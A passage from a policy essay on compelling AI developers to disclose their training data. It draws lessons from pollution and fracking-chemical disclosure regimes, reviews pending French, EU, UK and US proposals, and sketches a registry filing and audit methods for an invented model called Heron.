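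Confidentiality claims about training data should also expire. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a separate US law on chemicals, most such claims now expire after 10 years, and the first did so in June 2026 (J. J. Keller, *EPA publishes first round of expiring TSCA CBI claims*, 2026). A company that wants longer must justify an extension, or the EPA may publish the information without further warning (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*). Ten years would be far too long for AI, because other models overtook GPT-4 within three years.

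### Did pollution fall, or only the reports?

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day its data were first released, in June 1989, after allowing for the shares' normal movements. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell the most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This suggests that pressure from investors worked. But some of these companies may have lost value because their first reported emissions were unusually high, and such figures tend to fall back anyway. Cohen wrote in 2001 that researchers didn't fully understand how the inventory had changed companies' behaviour.

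Reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list throughout fell by 46% from 1988 to 1999, mostly in the first five years. Graham and Miller explain that executives wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters by the following year, so they chose quick fixes such as new cleaning routines. Reported releases fell by 21% between 2014 and 2023, according to EPA (2025).

These are falls in what companies reported, and there are reasons to think pollution fell by less. Companies could estimate their releases, choose among estimating methods and switch methods later. They could also reclassify waste without handling it differently. Graham and Miller cite a finding that such "paper changes" made up half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. These changes can also raise the figures. When the paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills'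 reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The large falls in reported emissions didn't always show up in the air. This doesn't prove that factories lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from cars and small businesses. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many real-world sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that factories weren't estimating them accurately.

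Where pollution did fall, disclosure may not have been the cause. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* attributes much of the reduction in oil refineries' toxic releases to conventional pollution rules. Cutting regulated pollutants often cuts other chemicals too. The inventory probably made some companies cleaner, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the 46% figure suggests.

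### Fracking fluid is the closest case

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. Their suppliers have long argued that the chemical mix is a valuable recipe. This mix resembles training data more than factory fumes do, because neighbours want to know the ingredients and rivals might copy them.

In 2011, two organisations of state officials launched FracFocus, an online registry where companies could report the chemicals used to frack each well. Many states later made reporting compulsory. Each form gives the well's location, its operator and the date, and lists the products in the fracking fluid with their ingredients and concentrations. Companies could usually mark an ingredient as a trade secret, and many states did not require them to justify the claim first.

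Companies often used this option. The EPA's analysis of forms filed up to early 2013 found that they had withheld about 11% of ingredients, and that more than 70% of forms withheld at least one. A 2016 paper by Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu, which covered more than 96,000 forms filed up to April 2015, put the share of ingredients withheld at 16.5%. Some of the rise may have come from new state laws that brought in companies that wanted to keep more ingredients secret, but compulsory reporting still didn't prevent the increase.

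Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies withheld up to four times less when they used the "systems approach", which lists every chemical in the whole fluid without linking any of them to a product. A standard form might show that a friction reducer from a particular supplier contains three chemicals, and a rival could learn from this how to make that product. The companies chose which format to use, so those with fewer secrets may have been readier to switch. But the result makes sense, because a rival learns much less from the combined list while a neighbour learns almost as much.

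Companies' claims that their recipes were valuable secrets were partly justified. In *Learning by Viewing?* (2018), Fetter, Steck and colleagues compared the chemicals that companies used in Pennsylvania wells before and after disclosure. They found that companies' recipes became more alike once they could see each other's. Companies that copied carefully got more productive wells, while the most productive companies experimented less. This is some of the best evidence that AI developers' fear of imitation is reasonable, though it concerns detailed recipes rather than lists of well-known data sources.

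The rules also seem to have reduced pollution. Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon, in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), looked in rivers and streams for salts typical of fracking wastewater. Concentrations fell after states introduced disclosure rules. This is stronger evidence than a fall in reported releases, because it comes from water samples rather than companies' own forms. Companies also spilled less, used fewer hazardous chemicals and polluted less for each unit of oil or gas. Other changes in drilling rules could explain some of the improvement, as at the refineries.

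Water quality improved even though companies kept many ingredients secret. Bonetti and colleagues found evidence that disclosure made public pressure easier. If neighbours know who drilled where and when, they can put pressure on a company without knowing every ingredient. A news publisher could similarly make good use of a list of crawled domains and dates, even if it never learned how the developer filtered the pages.

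### When people act on a disclosure

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains why some disclosure laws work better than others. For a law to work, people have to notice the information, understand it and change what they do. The company then has to notice their reaction and respond in the way the law intended. This is most likely when the information reaches people where and when they already make decisions, and when the company already tracks how those people behave.

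They cite the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows as a success. The later replication didn't confirm the reported fall in food poisoning there, but diners can use a grade in the window more easily than a file in a government office. Medical error reporting failed, in their view, because errors are hard to define and easy to hide, and most patients choose a hospital on the advice of their doctor or family.

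Drinking water reports show how much it can matter whether disclosures are sent directly to the public. Since the late 1990s, US water utilities have had to produce yearly reports on contaminants, and larger ones have had to mail them to customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water systems in 2008 and found that the mailing rule cut violations at the larger utilities by 30% to 44%. Customers can't usually switch to another water company, so managers may have just wanted to avoid complaints. The utilities also tested their own water, so their reports could have some of the same problems as those in the toxics inventory.

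Nobody mails the toxics inventory to households, and few people would think to look it up. The news organisation ProPublica found figures in the inventory that appeared to show dangerous emissions. The figures turned out to be false, but they had been public on the EPA's website without causing an outcry or prompting regulators to act. The evidence on whether households respond to the inventory is mixed. Contrary to earlier studies, Sanders found that people changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory covered new industries.

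Intermediaries can make a difficult database useful. In 1998, the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter a postcode and see nearby polluters, what was known about the chemicals, and how the facilities ranked. It cost about $450,000 to set up. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members that they would have to cut their releases further.

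Training data disclosures need something similar, because a novelist won't read 80 legal summaries. If developers published their sources in a standard format, an authors' group could build one search page for all of them. Large publishers would need less help because their lawyers already look for unauthorised copying. Business customers would be more likely to use the information if it appeared in the documents they check before buying a model.

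But people who use disclosures about training data have less influence over developers than their counterparts have in the environmental cases. A neighbour can object to a new well, while a novelist can do little to a developer except sue or complain publicly. Some developers might respond by licensing more books, and others by describing their data less clearly. Fung and colleagues would count both responses as effects of the law, but only the licensing as a sign that it was effective.

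### What would carry over to training data?

The systems approach is the easiest feature to adopt. Heron's developer could list all its named sources in alphabetical order, without saying how much it took from each, which filters it used, or which training stage used each source. A novelist would lose almost nothing from these omissions, which would keep most of the training recipe from rivals.

This would reduce the competitive harm from disclosure but not the legal risk, and the legal risk is probably why developers leave the crawled domains out of their EU summaries. Legal risk was less of an obstacle for the toxics inventory, because most of the releases it covers are legal and a factory that reports them usually isn't admitting to a violation.

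A list of sources that developers must always report, modelled on the EPA's list of chemicals, would help with the worst cases. It could include known pirate libraries and datasets found to contain abuse material, and the regulator could add others as people discovered them. However, Graham and Miller point out that manufacturers could replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, even a more toxic one. Substitution would be a bigger problem for training data, because a pirate library can change its name much faster than a factory can change its chemistry.

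Lower thresholds for dangerous items are also a good idea, but they would have to be very low. The PFAS threshold is 250 times lower than the usual one for chemicals a factory makes. If the EU divided its 3% threshold for naming public datasets by 250, a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset above 1.2 billion tokens. The developer could still leave out a collection of about 12,000 novels, assuming 100,000 tokens each, so the threshold for pirated books should be zero.

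A more serious problem is that training data has no natural unit. A kilogram of benzene is the same at every factory, but a token count depends on how the developer splits up text, and it doesn't apply naturally to images or video. A developer may also repeat its favoured sources, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3, so a law that required amounts would have to specify whether to count the repeats.

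No unit of measurement would show how much a source of training data matters, because even a tiny fine-tuning dataset can be important. Weight is a similarly flawed measure of pollution, since the companies that release the most pounds aren't necessarily the most dangerous. The inventory was still useful, mainly because people could compare sites and years. For training data, comparable answers about names, dates and permissions would probably be more useful than comparable quantities.

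Developers could also make changes in name only. A developer could have a model rewrite pirated books and report the result as synthetic data, or take web pages from a nonprofit's crawl instead of its own. Cohen warned that a company could similarly get off the list of top polluters by turning part of its business into a separate supplier. To prevent this, the form would have to require developers to report where the original text came from as well as who supplied the final version.

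Training data has no equivalent of an air monitor. The closest is a website's log, which shows when a known crawler visited and which pages it took. Publishers could compare their logs with a developer's list of domains and look for missing sites. But a log can't show whether the developer trained on the pages, and it may miss a disguised crawler. Statistical tests on a finished model are a poor substitute. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that tests of whether a language model had trained on a particular text barely beat guessing in most settings.

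Training data can be easier to check than pollution. Fumes disperse, so a factory often has to estimate what it released, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of the data it used. An inspector with access to that copy could count the files directly instead of relying on the developer's summary, as an auditor could under a securities-style rule. This works only if the developer has kept the data, or at least a full record of it. The EPA can penalise a factory that makes a serious error and has no records showing how it calculated the figure. A similar rule would stop developers from deleting their training data and then claiming that nobody could check it.

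## Which rules would make developers disclose useful information?

Governments could penalize developers more for staying silent about their training data, or require them to file answers to specific questions. Penalties would help some copyright owners but probably wouldn't lead developers to tell the public much, because so few customers reward disclosure. Required filings would work better, especially if courts held missing answers against the developer. Developers that used pirated books would still have a strong reason to lie, and tests on finished models are too unreliable to catch most of them.

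### Presuming that a developer used a work

Copyright owners often can't show what a developer trained on. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court that the questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

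Under a presumption of use, a court would assume that a developer used an owner's work unless the developer proved otherwise. In April 2026, the French Senate passed a bill to create such a presumption. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would apply it in civil cases, including those already under way. The owner would need only a clue from the system's development, deployment or output that made use of the work plausible.

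The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026) gives examples of clues that a model was trained on a book, such as the model repeating passages from it or writing in the author's style. Repeated passages are good evidence, but style is much weaker evidence because a model could pick it up from reviews, quotations and imitators.

The opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) objects that developers would have to prove a negative, which it calls impossible. The Senate committee had little sympathy for this argument from companies whose business is processing data. The committee is right about developers that have kept a searchable copy of their data, since they could search it for the book. A developer that deleted its data would struggle to show it hadn't used the book, so the bill would give developers a reason to keep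 good records.

The French bill might not reward developers for publishing records of their training data. If a developer published a list of the domains it had crawled, a newspaper on the list would have the kind of clue the bill requires. A developer that published nothing would be safer until its model produced incriminating output. The bill could therefore increase licensing and record-keeping without increasing public disclosure.

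The European Parliament voted by 460 to 71 for a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). It asks the European Commission to propose a presumption against developers that don't fully meet the resolution's transparency demands. A developer that lost in court would also pay the copyright owner's reasonable legal costs. But the demands include an itemised list of every copyrighted work a developer trained on, which hardly any developer that trains on the web could produce. A developer with a good but incomplete list would face the same presumption as one that published nothing, so it would have little reason to compile one.

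Neither version is law. The French National Assembly didn't examine the Senate's bill on 11 June, Burnod reported. An Assembly committee approved a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), but deputies ran out of time to consider the bill the next day (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026). The European Commission promised only to explore whether "complementary mechanisms" are needed to help owners get information (*Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, 2026).

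Even a successful presumption would establish only that the developer used the work, not that it broke the law. If the courts decide that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covers AI training, an owner who never opted out would gain little from the presumption.

### A right to demand records

The US Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let copyright owners demand a developer's records before suing. It would work like this:

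1. An owner swears that they believe in good faith that the developer trained on their work.
2. A court clerk issues a subpoena, without a judge having to review the evidence.
3. The developer hands over copies of the owner's works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty.
4. If it doesn't comply, courts presume that it copied the work, unless it proves otherwise.

Copyright owners could ask only about their own works, and courts could punish requests made in bad faith. Being able to ask would greatly help a novelist who can't afford to sue on suspicion. But she couldn't share the records without permission, so the public would learn nothing and customers still couldn't compare developers.

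The bill also doesn't clearly require a developer to reveal where it got a book. That omission is serious because Judge Alsup ruled in the Anthropic case that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. A developer confident of its fair-use defence might ignore the subpoena and accept the presumption that it copied the book.

### Making disclosure safer

A safe harbour would make disclosure less risky for developers. Congress tried a mild version in 1998 to get companies to share what they knew about the millennium bug, a fault that could make computers misread the year 2000. With some exceptions, plaintiffs couldn't use a company's statement about its readiness as evidence that the statement was true.

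The same rule would protect AI developers less. Silverman's lawyers used Meta's paper to find Books3, then looked for their clients' books in the dataset itself. Even if a court had excluded the paper from evidence, the lawyers would still have known where to look.

Limiting damages would be more effective. For example, Congress could set damages at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, but only if the developer had obtained the work lawfully and disclosed its use. This would still let the courts decide whether training is fair use, as the White House wants, according to Giella (2026) in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. But authors would give up possible damages, so they should get something useful in return, such as a way to search the data.

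Collective licensing could also make disclosure safer for developers. An organisation would license the works of many owners at once and divide the money among them, as music societies do for radio. The White House has suggested that Congress consider letting owners negotiate together without breaking antitrust law. The European Parliament wants voluntary licences for each sector. PROCIREP, which represents French film and television producers, expects a presumption of use to give owners more leverage in such negotiations.

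The effect on disclosure would depend on how the organisation collected and divided the money. It would need to know which works each developer had used if it paid owners according to use, but it might not if developers paid a flat fee or a levy. The Parliament opposes a flat-rate global licence. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a levy to fund open information in general, without giving each owner a right to payment.

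Compulsory licensing would be more disruptive. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) estimates that keeping the EU's opt-out system, rather than requiring permission for each work, would preserve €942 billion of additional GDP by 2035. Meta paid for the research, and the estimate assumes that requiring permission would substantially slow AI development. Biga's point about transaction costs is more convincing, because a developer couldn't realistically negotiate with the owner of every web page.

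### How far would the threshold move?

The earlier model of disputed data lets us roughly compare a presumption with a safe harbour. In that model, quality means legal cleanliness, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality. Disclosure costs a developer $0.50 per sale for each percentage point of disputed data, so developers with quality below 50 stay silent.

Suppose a presumption of use exposed silent developers to a third of that legal cost. A developer at 40 has 60 points of disputed data. If it disclosed, it would sell for $40 and lose $30 in legal costs. If it stayed silent, it would sell for $20, the average value of the silent developers, and lose $10. It would end up with $10 either way, so 40 is the new threshold.

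Suppose instead that a safe harbour halved the cost of disclosure to $0.25 per point. A developer at 33 that disclosed would sell for about $33 and lose about $17 to disclosure costs. It would keep about $17, roughly what buyers would pay if it stayed silent, so the threshold would fall to 33.

In general, if disclosure costs *k* per disputed point, silence costs *j*, and a share *m* of buyers responds to disclosure, the threshold is 100(*k* − *j*)/(*m*/2 + *k* − *j*). The last column of the table gives the results if only a tenth of buyers respond (*m* = 0.1).

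| Rule | Threshold if every buyer responds | Threshold if a tenth respond |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 50 | 91 |
| Presumption of use | 40 | 87 |
| Safe harbour | 33 | 83 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why these rules may work less well than hoped. If few buyers care about disclosure, making it cheaper gives developers little reason to disclose. Under a presumption, almost every developer could still be persuaded to disclose if silence cost as much as disclosure. But penalties that high would make some developers with heavily disputed data unprofitable, and they might leave the market. French industry groups have warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, though Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they gave no examples.

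### Where the proposed disclosure laws stand

No proposed US federal law on training data is close to passing. The TRAIN Act has been in a Senate committee since July 2025 and was first introduced in the House in January 2026 (Robertson, 2026, *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*).

The CLEAR Act would require much broader disclosure. US Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced it in February 2026 as *S. 3813* (2026). Developers would send the Copyright Office a notice with a detailed summary of every copyrighted work in their training data, as IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains. The Copyright Office would publish these notices in a database. Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that developers would file before releasing a model and face civil penalties if they didn't.

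A similar 2024 bill, which failed, would have set a penalty of at least $5,000, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. A fine near that minimum would do little to deter developers from withholding information. A developer that infringed seven registered works could owe at least $5,250 in statutory damages, so paying the minimum fine would be cheaper than supplying the evidence.

Four senators from both parties announced a more general AI transparency bill in September, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce on certain companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A draft House bill could have the opposite effect. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California's AB 2013 might be one of those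 laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

In 2025 the UK's House of Lords voted several times to make AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they had trained on, but the House of Commons rejected the idea each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed that June, instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months. In March 2026 they said they no longer favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out, but they didn't introduce a disclosure law.

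The European Commission is reviewing the EU's copyright rules. Its consultation on AI and copyright closed on 3 November (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)).

### A filing for Heron

A better filing could combine parts of these proposals with the rules for companies and factories. The example here is for an invented model, Heron, and uses illustrative numbers. No legislature has proposed the whole combination.

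Others have already suggested many of these rules. Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published a blueprint in 2024 that asked developers to name their datasets and sources, explain how they obtained and processed the data, and justify trade-secret claims case by case. The European Parliament suggested making the EU's intellectual property office a trusted intermediary between developers and copyright owners. The CLEAR Act includes a public database.

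| Subject | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, with the exact versions, and every other dataset by name | How much Heron used from each, and at which training stage |
| Crawled websites | Every domain in alphabetical order, with dates, including those taken from Common Crawl | Pages taken from each domain |
| Licensed data | "A licensed archive from a group of US regional newspapers", with the name visibly redacted | The name and the contract |
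| Books | How the developer got them: bought and scanned, licensed or downloaded | A list of titles and receipts |
| Users' data | Which products it came from, when, and how users could refuse | How much Heron used |
| Human-written examples and tasks | Their subjects, and whether employees or contractors wrote them | Suppliers, scoring methods and the tasks themselves |
| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it and what source text they rewrote | The instructions given to those models |
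| Filtering | "A quality filter trained on educational text", and how it applied opt-outs | The filter and its settings |
| Sources on an official list of pirate libraries and withdrawn datasets | The name of each one used, however small | Download records |

The public part is less detailed about processing than Open Future's blueprint, because the experiments on filters suggest that developers have a good reason to keep those methods secret. Open Future points out that EU law lets governments require disclosure of even genuine trade secrets in the public interest. A regulator could use that power if, for example, a filter caused a safety problem, without publishing every developer's methods.

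Each of the rules in the next table addresses a weakness in an existing summary or law.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer files in one public registry, in a standard format, by release day | Securities: the EDGAR database | Researchers had to hunt for EU summaries |
| It files for each new model, and within ten working days of finding illegal material or withdrawing a dataset | Securities: event reports | OpenAI's California statement covers all its systems at once |
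| Answers must be definite, and misleading half-truths are illegal | Securities: liability for omissions that mislead | Phrases such as "may be protected by copyright" |
| Redactions are visible, justified and expire after two years | Securities for the marking; environmental for the justification and expiry | The phrase "proprietary mix" |
| Public lists leave out amounts | Environmental: the combined lists of fracking chemicals | Developers left domain lists out of their EU summaries |
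| Some sources have no minimum amount | Environmental: listed chemicals and lower thresholds | The EU's 3% rule |
| A named senior manager signs | Environmental: the toxics inventory | Anthropic's California statement still had "[DRAFT]" in its title |
| Every large developer has an outside audit | Securities: audited accounts | Nobody checks a summary against the data |

Developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 10 million monthly users would submit the full filing. Smaller developers would name their datasets and any sources they used from the official list. A start-up that fine-tuned Heron would describe only the data it added and link to Heron's filing, which would settle a question AB 2013 leaves open. Ai2 could link to the data it already publishes.

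Some of the information given only to the regulator would become public later. The data mix and a fuller description of the filters would be published two years after release, except for any detail the developer showed was still valuable. Contracts with suppliers could stay secret for longer.

Fines could follow the EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover, with smaller daily fines for late filings. If a developer left a field blank, courts would also presume that it had used works of the kind that field covers. For example, if Heron's developer didn't explain where its books came from, a court would presume that it had used a novelist's book. Unlike the Parliament's version, this presumption would apply only to the missing answers, so a developer would benefit from each field it completed.

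### A search tool for copyright owners

The registry would also run a search tool, using an index supplied by the developer. A novelist would enter her name and a title, or paste in several passages from different chapters. The tool would show her whether her book was in Heron's training data, when the developer got the book, and whether it was bought, licensed, crawled or downloaded from a pirate library. Large publishers could upload a list of titles.

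The Commission already recommends that developers do something similar for websites on request, but they can refuse. The European Parliament would go further and have the intermediary notify owners, which would help people who never think to search. Notifying owners requires knowing who owns each work, so it would work better for books with good catalogue records than for personal blogs.

Searching by passage would produce some mistakes. A single matching paragraph might come from a review that quoted the book, so the tool would require several. The search might also miss a translation or a version rewritten by another model. Photographs would need digital fingerprints that still match after someone crops or resizes the image.

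Rivals could run thousands of searches to map a developer's data. The registry could reduce this risk by limiting searches and requiring users to swear that they own the works, as the TRAIN Act would. But it should let users share the results, since a confidentiality rule would make it harder for authors to act together.

### How could anyone check the filing?

The developer would have to keep its training data, or records detailed enough to reconstruct it, while the model was on sale and for three years afterwards. It would also have to give the registry a digital fingerprint of each data file at the start of training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so an inspector could later confirm that the developer hadn't removed material such as pirated books. The fingerprints wouldn't prove that the developer had listed every file.

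An inspector could look for undisclosed data by comparing the developer's filing with the training logs and the computing bill. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. If Heron had 100 billion parameters and its developer reported 10 trillion tokens, training should have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If the records showed 9 × 10²⁴, the developer might have left out 5 trillion tokens. A failed run could also explain the extra calculations, so the gap would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove that the developer lied. This check would miss a few hundred thousand pirated books, because training on them would add too few calculations to notice.

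Sampling works better for small sources if the auditor has the real data. An auditor would need about 30,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one from a source that makes up 0.01% of the mix. That is too many to trace by hand, but software could compare them in bulk with known pirate collections.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a stronger check in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the inspector repeats short stretches of training to see whether the claimed data produces the same changes. The check could expose a largely invented dataset, but it can miss small additions. It also requires the developer to save the right records from the start.

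Tests on the finished model are much less reliable. Membership inference tests usually judge whether a model was trained on a text by how confidently it predicts the words. Michael Duan and colleagues found that the tests they tried mostly did little better than guessing. One common measure is the chance that a test ranks a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models, a method that needs far more computation, and still scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

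A test that seems useful for detecting which books a model was trained on can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose an authors' group checks 10,000 novels, of which the developer used 1,000. If the test flags 20% of the used novels and 5% of the others, it will flag 200 correctly and 450 wrongly. Outsiders also can't easily measure the false-alarm rate, because they would have to retrain the same model without the books.

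Combining weak evidence from many texts gives better results. Pratyush Maini and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could distinguish collections of text a model had trained on from similar collections it hadn't, with no false positives in their experiments. A large newspaper could use this method, but it would need comparable articles that the developer definitely hadn't trained on. A novelist with one book probably wouldn't have enough text.

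Authors can also plant unusual sentences in their work and later test whether a model was trained on them. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tried this on a small model in 2024. Their test reached an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, but only for long sentences repeated 1,000 times. Developers that remove duplicates would probably delete many of the copies.

If a model reproduces long passages of a book word for word, that is good evidence that it trained on the text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. But the models they tested hadn't memorised most books, so failing to extract a book doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data. Regulators should use these tests to choose which developers to inspect, but they should still look at the data itself.

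### What could still go wrong?

Small developers would struggle with a rule that made them identify every copyrighted work. Mullin (2025), in *California’s A.B. 412*, called a California proposal to list every registered work an impossible standard that could crush start-ups. Heron's filing mostly avoids this problem because copyright owners would search for their own works. Small developers would still have to keep records of what they downloaded. The law firm Snell & Wilmer already suggests that developers log all their training material in case the CLEAR Act passes. Indexing trillions of tokens would cost money, but only large developers would have to do it.

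Open developers would remain more exposed to lawsuits than closed ones. Anyone can search Ai2's data and use it in a lawsuit, without any limits or a sworn statement. A cap on damages for lawfully obtained works would help open developers most, since they have already disclosed everything the law would require.

The filing would reveal less about valuable methods than a full technical report, but some risk would remain. An employee could leak the regulator's copy, or a hacker could steal it. Rivals could also combine answers that look harmless individually to infer a developer's methods. The domain list would be the most useful public field to them, but they would still be far from able to reproduce the training data without knowing how much came from each domain or how it was filtered.

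Some developers would object that the filing forced them to incriminate themselves. In the US, the constitutional right against self-incrimination doesn't protect companies, so the problem is mainly a practical one. Suppose Heron's developer had downloaded 200,000 pirated books. Admitting it could cost $620 million, at roughly the $3,100 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay. A fine of 3% of turnover would be less than that for any developer with a turnover below $20 billion, so such a developer might rationally lie and hope that nobody checked.

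The presumption of use wouldn't help against a complete but false answer, so preventing false answers would depend mostly on audits and on penalties for the managers who signed them. A temporary amnesty could encourage developers to reveal old cases, for example by capping damages for pirated books they disclosed within a year. Authors would have good reason to oppose an amnesty, because it would reward companies that broke the law. Without it, the filing would probably work better for new models than for old ones.

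Disclosure rules can also encourage companies to keep worse records, since a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. Heron's developer would gain little from this, because missing records would count against it. But keeping everything would conflict with privacy law when users asked the company to delete their chats. The developer could delete the chats and keep a record of when it collected and removed them, though an auditor could no longer check their contents.

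Formulaic answers would be easier to prevent in fields that accept only a dataset's name, a date, or a yes or no, because these leave lawyers little room for vague wording. Lawyers could still make the description of a data filter almost meaningless, so the regulator would have to reject bad descriptions early, before other developers copied them.

A stricter American law would also face stronger trade-secret claims than those in xAI's case against AB 2013. Keeping information about private suppliers confidential would address some of these claims, but the free-speech claim would remain.
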